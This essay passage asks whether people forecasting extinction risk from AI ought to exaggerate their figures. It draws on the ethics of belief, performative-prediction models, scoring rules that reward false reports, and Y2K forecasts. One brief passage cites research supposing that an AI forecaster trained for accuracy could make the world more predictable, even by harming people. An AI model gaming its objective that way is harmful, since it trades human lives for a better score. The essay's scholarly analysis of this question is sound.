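Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, tried something similar on himself. In his 2014 essay *Dark Arts of Rationality*, he recommends useful false beliefs to people who know what they are doing. His milder technique is to keep a belief in a mental compartment. He thinks it moderately probable that he can eventually understand any human idea, but when he faces a hard technical problem, he enters a state of mind in which he is certain of it.

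In the stronger version, the person holds the false belief all the time. Soares had convinced his intuitions that unfriendly AI was very likely to arrive within twenty years, and he worked best when he felt "a hard 15 year timer". When he reflected, his view was much vaguer. He thought in terms of decades and saw a real chance that other dangers would come first, or that little would change in his lifetime.

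He says he needed the false deadline because of specialisation. If the world should spend 30% of its effort on problem A, it is more efficient for 30% of researchers to work on A full-time than for everyone to give it 30% of their time. But someone who chooses A then has to work as though it were everything, while still feeling intuitively that it is only 30% of what matters. A commenter on *a dialogue on doublethink*, a forum post critical of such techniques, defends them more generally, saying that many people who reason better than the commenter does still achieve little because they are "motivation-limited, not accuracy-limited".

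Soares comes closer than anyone else in the AI debate to admitting that he chose a forecast for its effect. But he meant the forecast only for himself, as something to feel, and he published his actual belief alongside it. He didn't recommend the strong version to others, and he listed guilt, intense stress and cognitive dissonance among its side effects. A note at the top of the essay now disclaims it and says that all the benefits are available "without once compromising your epistemics". The note doesn't explain how, which matters because in 2014 he had looked for alternatives and found none that worked.

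Anyone who asks such a person for an estimate also risks being misled. Soares warned that he relies on his intuitions whenever he isn't paying attention. If an interviewer had surprised him with a question about timelines, he might well have answered fifteen years. Anna Salamon's *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010) describes how people often fail to update every belief that a new fact bears on, even when they aren't trying to deceive themselves. Someone who keeps a false belief on purpose has to remember to correct for it each time.

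### What a useful falsehood costs

Clifford first presented *The Ethics of Belief*, the essay that made James's climber hesitate, as an address to the Metaphysical Society in 1876, according to Oliveira's *Clifford, William Kingdon*. It begins with a shipowner who suspects that his emigrant ship isn't seaworthy. He tells himself that she has survived many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board, until he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief. Clifford concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence.

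Clifford's shipowner talks himself into a low estimate, while the agitators in Clifford's other example are closer to the alarmist. They become convinced that members of a certain religion on their island are stealing children, and they publish accusations against them. The agitators are sincere and mean to protect children, but a commission finds that the accused are innocent and that a fair inquiry would have shown this. Clifford says that even if the accusations had been true, the agitators would have had no right to make them. Jonas excuses a mistaken warning by what it achieved, but Clifford requires even a correct warning to rest on fair inquiry.

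Taken literally, Clifford's rule is too strict. James compared it to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. The rule is easier to follow if beliefs come in degrees, because someone with little evidence can hold a credence and be ready to change it. It then allows people to estimate the probability of extinction from AI, which some of Hubinger's critics would like it to forbid, but not to change the estimate because of the effect the change would have.

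Many philosophers add that a benefit is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2022) explains evidence as information about whether a belief is likely to be true. If someone offers the engineer a million dollars to believe that the dam is safe, she has a good reason to want the belief, and perhaps to have a hypnotist instill it, but the offer is not evidence about the dam. This explains why it is so hard to knowingly adopt a belief for its benefits. The climber remains an exception, because his confidence affects whether he will get across. *Rationality*, a set of summaries of Yudkowsky's essays, allows for this exception by saying that emotions shouldn't change beliefs about events "that do not depend causally on your emotions".

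The wrong-kind-of-reason argument doesn't apply to a colleague who believes the risk is 25% but says it is 40%, because speaking is an action, and benefits are the right kind of reason for an action. If the statement is wrong, it is wrong because it is a lie, and the objection has to rest on what lying does to other people and to the speaker.

Yudkowsky describes one such effect in two 2008 essays, "Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies" and "Dark Side Epistemology". Because facts are connected, a lie needs further lies to protect it, and eventually the liar has to defend bad rules of reasoning as well. In the dam example, both engineers put the risk at 30% even if nobody repairs the dam, so pessimism about the council can't justify a higher overall figure. As soon as a councillor asks the colleague to justify 40%, the colleague will have to misstate the inspection itself, and then perhaps explain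 why the seepage measurements look better than they should.

If people discover an exaggeration, they may also discount later estimates that are accurate. Suppose the town learns about the exaggeration and the councillors start halving whatever engineers tell them. A few years later, another dam has a 40% chance of failing. The councillors take the 40% to mean 20% and do nothing, because they ignore any risk below a third. An engineer who wants them to believe 40% now has to say 80%. Clifford expected something like this when he wrote that a man who is careless about truth makes his neighbours ready to deceive him. Fauci met some of this distrust after he explained his herd-immunity figures.

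The benefit may still outweigh these harms if the exaggeration would cut the risk of hundreds of deaths from 25% to 7.5% and nobody would ever find out. But the colleague has to be right about the dam, about how the councillors will react to 40%, and about whether they will discover the lie. People who warn of extinction from AI are addressing governments, companies and the public at once, and can hardly know how all of them will respond to any particular number.

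Frightening people also wears them out. *Consider chilling out in 2028* accepts alarm as the right response in a burning house, but compares the danger from AI to a house sinking into quicksand over decades, which is too long for people to stay frightened. Its author reports seeing burnout, "Machiavellian tactics" and deceit about the purpose of projects among people who worry about AI, though this is one insider's impression. The author also speculates that old emotional pain leads some of these people to choose what they say "for effect, not for truth", but admits that this would be hard to disprove.

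The philosopher Carissa Véliz treats predictions as bids for power in her book *Prophecy* (2026). Harford takes from it the story of Louis XI's astrologer, who survived because the king could test his prediction only by killing him, and wouldn't take that chance. Nobody wants to test a forecast of extinction either, so the forecaster gains influence with little risk of being proved wrong. But a forecast that AI will be safe and enormously profitable also gives the forecaster power. Véliz's point is a good reason to ask who gains from either forecast, but we can't use it to decide which to believe.

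### Keeping the credence and changing the stance

In 1992 the philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen each separated belief from acceptance. Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which people can't adopt at will, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise, which they can. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent when preparing the case while privately doubting it. Bratman added that acceptance can vary with the task. Someone planning a house may accept that it will cost the top of the builder's range, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster, but still choose a lower figure in a bet with a friend.

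The engineer can likewise accept that the dam will fail when she plans evacuation routes, and still say 12% when the council asks how likely that is. Even Clifford allows this, writing that it is often "our duty to act upon probabilities" where the evidence doesn't justify belief. James would have objected, because he thought belief was measured by action, so forbidding someone to believe something meant forbidding them to act as if it were true. But a climber who gives himself a 40% chance of making a jump can still attempt it if staying put means certain death.

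Acceptance helps less with Soares's nerves. Lengbeyer (2025), in *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, observes that people can suppose whatever they like but have less freedom in what they believe. A supposition that takes no effort to adopt may do little to energize someone, and Soares's complaint was that his considered conclusions didn't move him.

In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), Julia Galef recommends drawing motivation from the quality of the bet. When Elon Musk founded SpaceX, he put its chance of success at about one in ten, and he went ahead because he thought the goal was worth attempting even if he would probably fail. A person who thinks this way knows the odds from the start, so bad news is less of a shock, and they have no false belief to protect. It is encouraging that at least one very ambitious project began this way. But readers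 know about Musk's estimate because SpaceX succeeded, and few books cover founders who accepted long odds and then gave up from discouragement.

Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity", posted on 1 April 2022, applies the same idea at much worse odds. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI, and he refused to offer a more hopeful figure to raise morale. Instead, he changed the goal to improving humanity's odds of survival, and counted each doubling of the odds as an equal achievement, whether it raises the chance from about 1% to 2% or from 50% to 67%. Under this goal, someone with almost no hope of winning can still do work that counts.

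Yudkowsky also warned against planning as though a convenient assumption were true because otherwise all is lost. A plan that relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, applies to less than 1% of possible futures. Acceptance carries the same danger if people forget which premises they adopted for convenience. The post is dated April Fools' Day, which complicates its use as an example of plain speaking. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all a joke, and Yudkowsky's answer leaves readers to decide.

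All of this is advice to individuals, but a motivator usually needs other people. In "Believing In" (2024), Salamon distinguishes believing that something will happen, which is a prediction, from believing in it, which is closer to investing in it. A woman who believes in the bakery she wants to open is committing herself and inviting others to join her, even if she thinks most new bakeries fail. Similarly, one of James's train passengers can say "I'll get up if you will" without predicting that the whole carriage will rise, and if enough passengers say it, that prediction becomes reasonable. But people often express this kind of commitment as a prediction, as founders do when they tell new staff that the company will succeed. Speakers who want to be honest have to make clear that they are expressing commitment rather than making a prediction, and this may weaken the effect.

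Yudkowsky has also proposed that people stop discussing p(doom) and instead tell each other the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Unlike a percentage, the answer shows what someone thinks the danger consists of, and someone who isn't worried can answer "nothing". A speaker who wants action can ask for it directly instead of looking for a number that will produce it.

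Asking which policy would prevent a disaster leaves unclear whose policy is meant, and a treaty between governments is very different from a rule inside one company. Several measures might also work together although none is sufficient alone. The word "prevent" doesn't specify how low the risk must be. If repairs would bring a dam's risk down to 5%, two engineers who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether the repairs are enough or the town must drain the reservoir. People can also exaggerate a policy for effect as easily as a percentage, for example by demanding a total ban in the hope of getting a licensing law.

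An engineer can honestly tell councillors that a dam has a 30% chance of failing if nobody repairs it and a 5% chance if they do. This pair of forecasts shows both the size of the danger and what repairs would achieve, and it is more alarming than a single forecast of 12% that allows for the chance of repair. It still won't persuade councillors who ignore any risk below a third. An honest engineer can only try to change that threshold, perhaps by asking whether they would board a plane with a 30% chance of crashing. If she succeeds, they will also take the next 30% estimate seriously, which a false 40% would not have taught them to do. But persuading them may take years, and the dam could fail before then.

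## Models of forecasts that change what they forecast

Even an honest forecast can become inaccurate because people act on it. If the engineer's warning leads the town to repair the dam, the repair changes the risk, and an estimate that was accurate when she wrote it may be wrong afterward. Social scientists have studied this problem for about a century.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

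The sociologist Robert K. Merton raised the problem that a prediction can change what it predicts in a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. One of his examples was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. After socialists spread the prediction, workers organised and bargained collectively, which slowed the trend.

Merton is better known for the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, which starts out false and provokes behaviour that makes it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. The prophet can then cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along. Merton mentioned the reverse, a prophecy that prevents its own fulfilment, only in a footnote, where he called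 it the "suicidal prophecy". This kind matters most to people who warn of dangers, and it is why Jonas thought it unjust to mock them when no disaster came. With either kind, the outcome doesn't show whether the forecaster had good grounds.

Merton thought the pattern occurs only in human affairs, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Whether a predicted catastrophe happens usually depends on both nature and people, as it does in the engineer's case.

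In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and therefore invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*.

### A forecast that survives publication

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion doesn't follow. Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices. All three asked whether a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can choose a figure that takes the reaction into account.

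Take a danger whose risk depends on what the forecaster announces. Let p be the announced probability, and r(p) the true risk once people have heard it and responded:

r(p) = 0.40 − 0.30p

If the forecaster announces 0%, nobody takes extra precautions and the risk is 40%. If she announces 100%, people do everything they can and the risk falls to 10%, so her figure is very useful but far too high. If she announces 40%, which would have been right if nobody had heard it, the risk falls to 28% and her figure is again too high. A correct announcement p has to equal the risk that follows it, so p = 0.40 − 0.30p. The solution, p = 0.40/1.30, or about 30.8%, is called the fixed point.

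A graph can show why such a point exists. The announced probability runs along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both from 0 to 100%. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a forecast is correct wherever the response line meets that diagonal. In the example, the response line starts at 40% on the left edge, above the diagonal, and ends at 10% on the right edge, below it, so it must cross the diagonal somewhere in between.

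The same holds for responses of other shapes, provided only that they are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the risk jump. Risk can't be less than 0% or more than 100%, so the curve can't start below the diagonal or finish above it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner invite the reader to draw a line from the left edge of the square to the right without leaving the square or lifting the pencil. Any such line touches the diagonal.

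The forecaster can find the fixed point by trial and error, announcing each resulting risk as the next forecast. Announcing 40% leads to a risk of 28%, announcing 28% leads to 31.6%, and the next two attempts give 30.5% and 30.8%. Each error is 30% as large as the one before, though errors could grow if the response were steeper than the diagonal. For a one-off disaster, she has to work out the fixed point before announcing anything, so she must already know how people will respond.

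Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose people respond only half as strongly, so that r(p) = 0.40 − 0.15p. The correct announcement is now 34.8%. A forecaster whom nobody heeds should announce 40%. Two experts who agree about everything, including how the public reacts to each of them, can therefore be right to announce different numbers if the public heeds one more than the other, for example because one is famous.

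There may also be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper forecasts the chance of a bank run. If it prints 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run becomes the number it printed.

Whether a forecast is self-defeating or self-fulfilling depends on how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, while depositors in a bank run and the passengers on William James's train are trackers. Someone who works on a danger because everyone else neglects it is a hermit, so a forecast of general neglect will bring that person in. Trackers will stay away after the same forecast and make it true. A warning that ends with "and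 nobody will do anything about it" may therefore be self-defeating among hermits and self-fulfilling among trackers.

Palacio-Vera finds that with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if forecasters don't know how much people believe them. But the model assumes that people revise their expectations after each mistaken forecast, and nobody can do that after an extinction.

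### Why good scores can require a false report

Even a forecaster who knows the fixed point may have a reason not to announce it. A proper scoring rule is meant to reward honest forecasts. A common one, the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the risk is 30% regardless of the forecast, honesty minimizes the expected penalty, which is 0.21 for a forecast of 30% and 0.22 for a forecast of 40%.

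When the announcement changes the risk, the expected penalty is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

where r is the risk after the announcement. The term (p − r)² punishes the false report. The term r(1 − r) measures how unpredictable the event is, and it shrinks as the risk moves away from 50%. At the fixed point the false-report term is zero, and because it is squared, a small exaggeration costs almost nothing. But the exaggeration also lowers the risk, which makes the event easier to predict. With r(p) = 0.40 − 0.30p, the whole penalty comes to 0.40 − 1.10p + 1.60p², which is lowest at p = 1.10/3.20, or about 34.4%.

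| Announced probability | True risk afterwards | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% | 0.400 |
| 30.8% (correct) | 30.8% | 0.213 |
| 34.4% (best score) | 29.7% | 0.211 |
| 100% (lowest risk) | 10.0% | 0.900 |

So a forecaster who wants only a good score overstates the risk by 4.7 percentage points. Her incentive to do so is weak, since the false figure improves her expected score by only about 1%. The Brier score also severely penalizes a forecast of 100%, so it would still discourage wild exaggeration even though it doesn't guarantee honesty.

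The best-scoring announcement can also understate the risk. If the response were r(p) = 0.90 − 0.30p, the best-scoring announcement would be 65.6%, after which the true risk would be 70.3%. When the risk is above 50%, the event becomes more predictable as it becomes more likely, so the forecaster scores better by announcing a lower figure and letting the risk rise.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general, assuming an expert who knows how people will respond and cares only about the expected score. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some response with a single fixed point for which the expert expects a better score by reporting something else. If responses vary smoothly and somewhat randomly, the best report is almost never a fixed point. For the Brier score, they show that the error is at most the steepness of the response multiplied by the report's distance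 from 50%. In the worked example, this bound is 0.30 × 15.6, which matches the 4.7 points above.

For a yes-or-no event, the person paying the expert can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, provided they know an upper limit on how strongly forecasts affect the risk. But the payments become absurd. Oesterheld and colleagues mention paying a human millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. No proper scoring rule can make the error as small as desired when there are three or more possible outcomes, as when someone wants separate probabilities for extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither.

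In the paper's simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen responses, the best-scoring reports were typically wrong by several percentage points and sometimes by much more. The simulations with two outcomes cover only cases where the forecast pulls the risk towards it, so we can learn little from them about warnings that reduce the risk. The problem is worst with one influential forecaster. The paper's result is more encouraging for prediction markets, which settle near a fixed point if each trader carries little weight, because no trader gains much by trying to influence the outcome.

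Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits, which make the expert face an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the truth. In one of Chan's models, the probability drifts towards the forecast. In the other, a very confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. Chan proves that in both models no strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal, except when the probability is 50% or the outcome is already certain. Heavier penalties bring the report closer to the truth but never make it match exactly.

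In Chan's model, a fixed salary combined with the audit penalty does work, because the expert then gains nothing by influencing events. But the auditor must be able to recognise the true probability, and Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible. This is normally the case with forecasts about extinction.

Chan also defines honesty differently from Oesterheld and colleagues. In Chan's models, the honest report is the probability before the announcement, 40% in the worked example. For Oesterheld and colleagues, it is 30.8%, the figure that is true once people have heard it. A speaker could defend either number in good faith, and few people who ask for a p(doom) specify which one they want.

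### When no single number is right

The 1954 result depends on continuity, which may fail. Suppose the council repairs the dam only if the announced risk is 20% or more, and the repair cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. If the engineer announces anything below 20%, the true risk is 30% and her figure is too low. If she announces 20% or more, the true risk is 5% and her figure is too high. On the square, the response line runs flat above the diagonal and then drops below it at 20% without touching it, so no single number she could announce is correct.

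The Brier score creates a bad incentive here. The forecaster gets the lowest penalty by announcing exactly 20%, which is four times the true risk and the smallest false alarm that works. Someone who exaggerates to save the town and someone who wants only a good score would choose the same number.

Jumps like this may be common. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics such as Henshel, who argued in 1995 that the continuous responses assumed in the 1954 proofs rarely occur in society. Council votes and decisions to sign a treaty, for example, have only two outcomes. Even without such thresholds, a correct forecast may not exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a correct public prediction can fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved economies unless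 it is based on a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can sometimes give an accurate estimate because she is unsure how her audience will respond. Suppose the engineer thinks the council's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%. Each extra point she announces in that range then adds five percentage points to the chance of repair. Averaged over her uncertainty, the risk falls smoothly as the announced figure rises, and the two are equal at 18.9%. That figure accurately states her credence, although an observer who knew the council's threshold would put the risk at either 30% or 5%. The difficulty is therefore greatest for forecasters who know their audience well, who are also the best placed to manipulate it.

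Perdomo (2025) offers another solution in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster who chooses each forecast at random, with suitable probabilities, can be right on average even when people's response changes abruptly. If many towns had such dams and councils, an engineer could announce just under 20% six times in ten and exactly 20% the other four. The average risk would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, which matches the average announcement. Perdomo proves that a learning procedure can find such forecasts without knowing how people respond, as long as it can observe enough outcomes.

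But Perdomo also stresses that these forecasts can be undesirable. Matching the outcome is a poor goal if the forecaster influences the outcome. The engineer's calibrated lottery leaves an average risk of 20%, whereas announcing 20% every time would have left a risk of 5%. A forecast can pass every such test of accuracy and still have the worst squared error available.

The engineer's pair of conditional forecasts is the better answer because both remain correct whatever the council decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example, in which officials impose social distancing if they hear that a large COVID-19 outbreak is more likely than not, and distancing prevents it. Any single unconditional forecast is wrong, but the pair "many cases without distancing, few with it" is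 right. Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts when they project temperatures for each of several emissions scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues prove when a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. If we know only which things can influence which others, the guarantee holds exactly when the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated condition. The engineer's pair of forecasts would fail this requirement if a frightened town lowered the reservoir instead of repairing the dam, because the risk without repairs would then be well below 30%. Her condition has to cover everything people might do in response. That is manageable for a dam, but for AI, "if nothing is done" would have to cover laws, treaties, company policies and the private caution of thousands of engineers.

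### The half that nobody tests

Conditional forecasts allow exaggeration in a different way. Suppose the engineer says the dam has a 90% chance of failing if nobody repairs it and a 5% chance if the council does. Once the council repairs it, anyone who grades her forecast can check only the 5%, which was honest. Because her warning worked, nobody will see what would have happened without the repair. Arguments about whether the Y2K computer bug was ever dangerous are hard to settle for the same reason.

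Boeken and colleagues show that when a decision-maker takes whichever action looks best, no proper scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about the actions not taken. Ordinary scoring rules can even reward lies that lead to worse decisions. In an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to the better action and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely rates the better action at 20%, the decision-maker takes the worse one, which is more predictable, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

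They also prove that no ordinary scoring rule reliably produces correct forecasts across such situations in general, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the chosen action. They offer two solutions. The first pays forecasters mainly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. This leads to the right decision, but the engineer earns the same whether she says 30% or 90% for the unrepaired dam. The second estimates the forecast's error from repeated outcomes, which requires at least two observations of each action that people take. Neither helps much with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

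Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes competition instead. Two or more forecasters each receive their own score minus the average of the others' scores. If one steers the decision-maker towards an easier question, the question becomes easier for everyone and the advantage cancels out. In Othman and Sandholm's example, if one forecaster dishonestly forecasts 20% for the better action, a rival honestly forecasts 50%, and the decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast for each action, she takes the better action. The dishonest forecaster then scores 0.09 less than the rival on average.

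Hudson proves that under this scheme the decision-maker ends up with the best action and an honest forecast for it. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption in any field and especially for AI risk. The scheme also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that aren't taken. The engineer could lose points for a drastic lie about the unrepaired dam, but only if a rival responds by playing down the danger enough that the council decides not to repair it.

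Some methods reward honesty on both halves of a forecast. Hudson discusses choosing actions on which the forecasters disagree, and earlier researchers suggested choosing at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. Both methods would sometimes mean leaving a dangerous dam unrepaired to find out who was right. No council should agree to that, and Hudson accepts that people often can't commit to sufficiently bad actions.

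Much of this research concerns AI systems that might one day make forecasts for people. A system trained only for accuracy could learn to make the world more predictable, and Hudson writes that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." Human forecasters have other motives. Most people who state a p(doom) don't expect anyone to score it, and their incentive to exaggerate comes from how listeners might respond.

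### Exaggerating to a sceptic

Suppose you believe the risk is 10% and a friend believes it is 1%. The friend respects you and will move to the average of their number and the one you state. If you say 10%, the friend ends up at 5.5%. To bring the friend to 10%, you have to say 19%, because (1% + 19%)/2 = 10%.

On the forum LessWrong, the user thebigmuscle described this incentive for p(doom) using a hypothetical example with almost the same figures, in which a speaker who believes 10% says 20% to a friend who believes 1%. Nobody in the discussion admits to having done this. One reply asked whether the incentive was symmetric, since the friend could say 0.1% to pull the speaker's estimate down.

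Whether exaggeration works equally well in both directions depends on how people combine numbers. Suppose a listener believes the risk is 10% and a friend believes it is 1%. If the listener takes a simple average, the friend gains little by saying 0.1% instead, because 1% is already close to zero. The listener ends up at 5.05% rather than 5.5%. But people may think in ratios, so that 0.1% is as far below 1% as 10% is above it. If the listener multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root, hearing 0.1% moves them from 10% to 1%. The optimist then has the easier task, because the person at 10% would have to say 100% to bring the friend up to 10%.

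Other pressures can outweigh the wish to persuade. Someone in the exchange complained that people get judged for having a high p(doom), and that the incentives at one workplace favour a lower figure. thebigmuscle agreed that personal and professional incentives could go either way, but thought the moral incentive always favoured exaggerating, and admitted having trouble explaining why. This is probably because someone who fears extinction thinks too little alarm is a worse mistake than too much. But someone who thinks the danger is small may worry just as sincerely about wasted effort and needless fear.

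Now suppose the friend realises that people who say 19% believe 10%. She works backwards to your real credence and averages it with her own, which puts her at 5.5% again. To move her to 10%, you now have to say 37%. If she corrects for that too, you need 73%, and after one more round you would need 145%. Since estimates can't exceed 100%, everyone who wants to raise the alarm ends up giving numbers close to it.

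This also hurts honest speakers. The councillors halved the later engineer's estimate of 40%, even though it was accurate. If you truthfully say 10% but the friend assumes that everyone exaggerates as in the first round, she infers that you believe 5.5% and moves her own estimate only to 3.25%.

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out where this process can settle in a 1982 paper, *Strategic Information Transmission*. They studied "cheap talk", in which the speaker faces no direct penalty for any statement and the listener can't check what she hears. If the listener knows that the speaker wants her to believe something somewhat different from the truth, she can't trust precise statements. At best she can learn roughly where the truth lies, and the further apart their aims are, the less precisely she can learn it.

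In a simple version of their model, the listener starts out thinking every risk from 0% to 100% equally likely. She knows that the speaker wants her estimate to end up ten percentage points above his own. He can then tell her only whether his estimate is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 30%. She takes "low" to mean 15% on average and "high" to mean 65%. A speaker who believes exactly 30% has no preference between the two messages, because he would like her to believe 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%. He prefers "low" if he believes less than 30% and "high" if he believes more. If he said "42%", she would learn only that his estimate is above 30%. If he wants her estimate to be 25 or more points above his own, she can learn nothing from what he says.

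This may be too pessimistic for p(doom), because listeners can check some of the reasons behind a number, and because people sometimes back their words with sacrifices, as Jacob Coxon did by giving up equity. The model is too optimistic, however, in assuming that listeners know the direction of the speaker's bias. A reader of AI forecasts may not know whether a researcher has raised a figure to cause alarm or lowered it to avoid ridicule, and so can't tell whether to adjust it up or down.

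A false alarm can do more harm than good if people discount the forecaster's later warnings. With r(p) = 0.40 − 0.30p, announcing a risk of 100% lowers the actual risk to 10%, while announcing the honest forecast of 30.8% lowers it to 30.8%. That extra reduction of 20.8 percentage points is the best argument for exaggerating. But suppose people then find out and ignore the forecaster's later warnings about other dangers of the same size. Each of those dangers keeps its full 40% risk, 9.2 points more than if an honest forecaster had given the warning. By the third later warning, the total added risk exceeds the original reduction. This calculation gives little reason for honesty to someone who expects to give only one warning that matters, as many people who fear extinction from AI do.

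## Y2K and other disasters that did not come

Governments and companies spent the late 1990s fixing the Y2K (year 2000) problem, which might have made computers fail when 2000 began. Very little failed. People still argue about whether the warnings led to enough repairs to prevent a disaster or there had never been much danger. Y2K is probably the best-known candidate for a self-defeating prophecy. One of the people who warned about it put a probability on the danger and revised it in public.

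### The fault and the cost

Early programmers stored years as two digits, so 1998 became 98. In an oral history by Columbia Engineering, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls that the habit went back to punch cards, the most popular of which held only about 80 characters. A computer that read 00 as 1900 would get most calculations with dates wrong. It would calculate, for example, that a loan taken out in 1995 had run for minus 95 years. In the same oral history, Martyn Thomas, who led international Y2K work for Deloitte Consulting, describes a British grocer in the late 1980s whose software rejected a delivery of tinned meat. The use-by date was 01/00, so the software calculated that the meat was more than 80 years old.

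Correcting a single date was easy. Programmers could store four digits instead of two, or use "windowing", which The Conversation describes as a rule that treats, say, 00 to 50 as the 2000s and 51 to 99 as the 1900s. But a large bank might run more than 50,000 programs that passed dates to one another, so a change to one could require changes to many others, and all of them needed testing. People also feared that chips inside power stations, lifts and aircraft had the same fault, which nobody could correct without replacing the hardware.

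The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, puts the cost at about A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. He suspects that the Australian figure is too high, because the federal government was more thorough than most organisations yet spent only A$544 million on its whole programme. The worldwide figure is no more certain. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes the same total to a *Newsweek* journalist and also gives several lower estimates. Young (2000), in *Reflection on Y2K*, cites another worldwide estimate from the Gartner Group, a research firm that advised clients on Y2K.

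| Who made the estimate | United States (US$ billion) | World (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | 8.34 (federal government only) | – |
| Commerce Department | about 100 | – |
| International Data Corporation | 134 | 320 |
| Gartner Group | 150–225 | 300 |
| *Newsweek* journalist | – | 500 |

The US federal total is less than 3% of Gartner's worldwide estimate, so almost all the supposed spending was by businesses and other governments, which kept no common accounts. Some of the money bought new computers that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway. The extra spending caused by the warnings was therefore smaller than the totals, but still enormous.

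### Yardeni's odds

Most of those who predicted disaster gave no probability. According to a page by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, the software author Ed Yourdon wrote in March 1998 that the US government as people knew it would fail on 1 January 2000, "Period". Yourdon probably believed this, since he had already moved from New York to rural New Mexico because of Y2K.

Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, explained his probabilities in an online book, *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998). He writes that in July 1997 he saw a 30% chance of a worldwide recession as severe as that of 1973–74. He raised this to 40% in testimony to Congress that November and to 60% in March 1998. He raised it again to 70% in July 1998 (American Banker, *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause*).

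A little evidence suggests that Yardeni chose these figures for their effect. He admitted that they came from no economic model and said he gave a probability "to communicate my level of conviction and concern". Conviction is close to credence, but concern also depends on how bad the recession would be, which shouldn't affect its probability. He certainly wanted people to act. In an April 1998 talk to bankers, published as *How High a Penalty?*, he called for an emergency budget of at least $100 billion and argued that preparing for the worst cases might prevent some of them. *The Y2K Stimulus*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial from that spring, notes that he called himself a "Y2K alarmist".

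The way Yardeni changed his figure suggests that he was sincere. In January 1998 he announced that he would probably go to 60% if the next federal progress report still suggested that vital government computers might not be ready. He read the March report that way and raised the figure accordingly. Someone who only wanted to cause alarm could have set the same condition if they expected bad news, but would have found it awkward to raise the figure after good news. Yardeni also promised to lower the odds if things improved. On 3 January 2000 he told a conference call that he would say he had been wrong if the next few days stayed smooth, according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely*. None of this is comparable to Fauci's admission that he had looked at polls.

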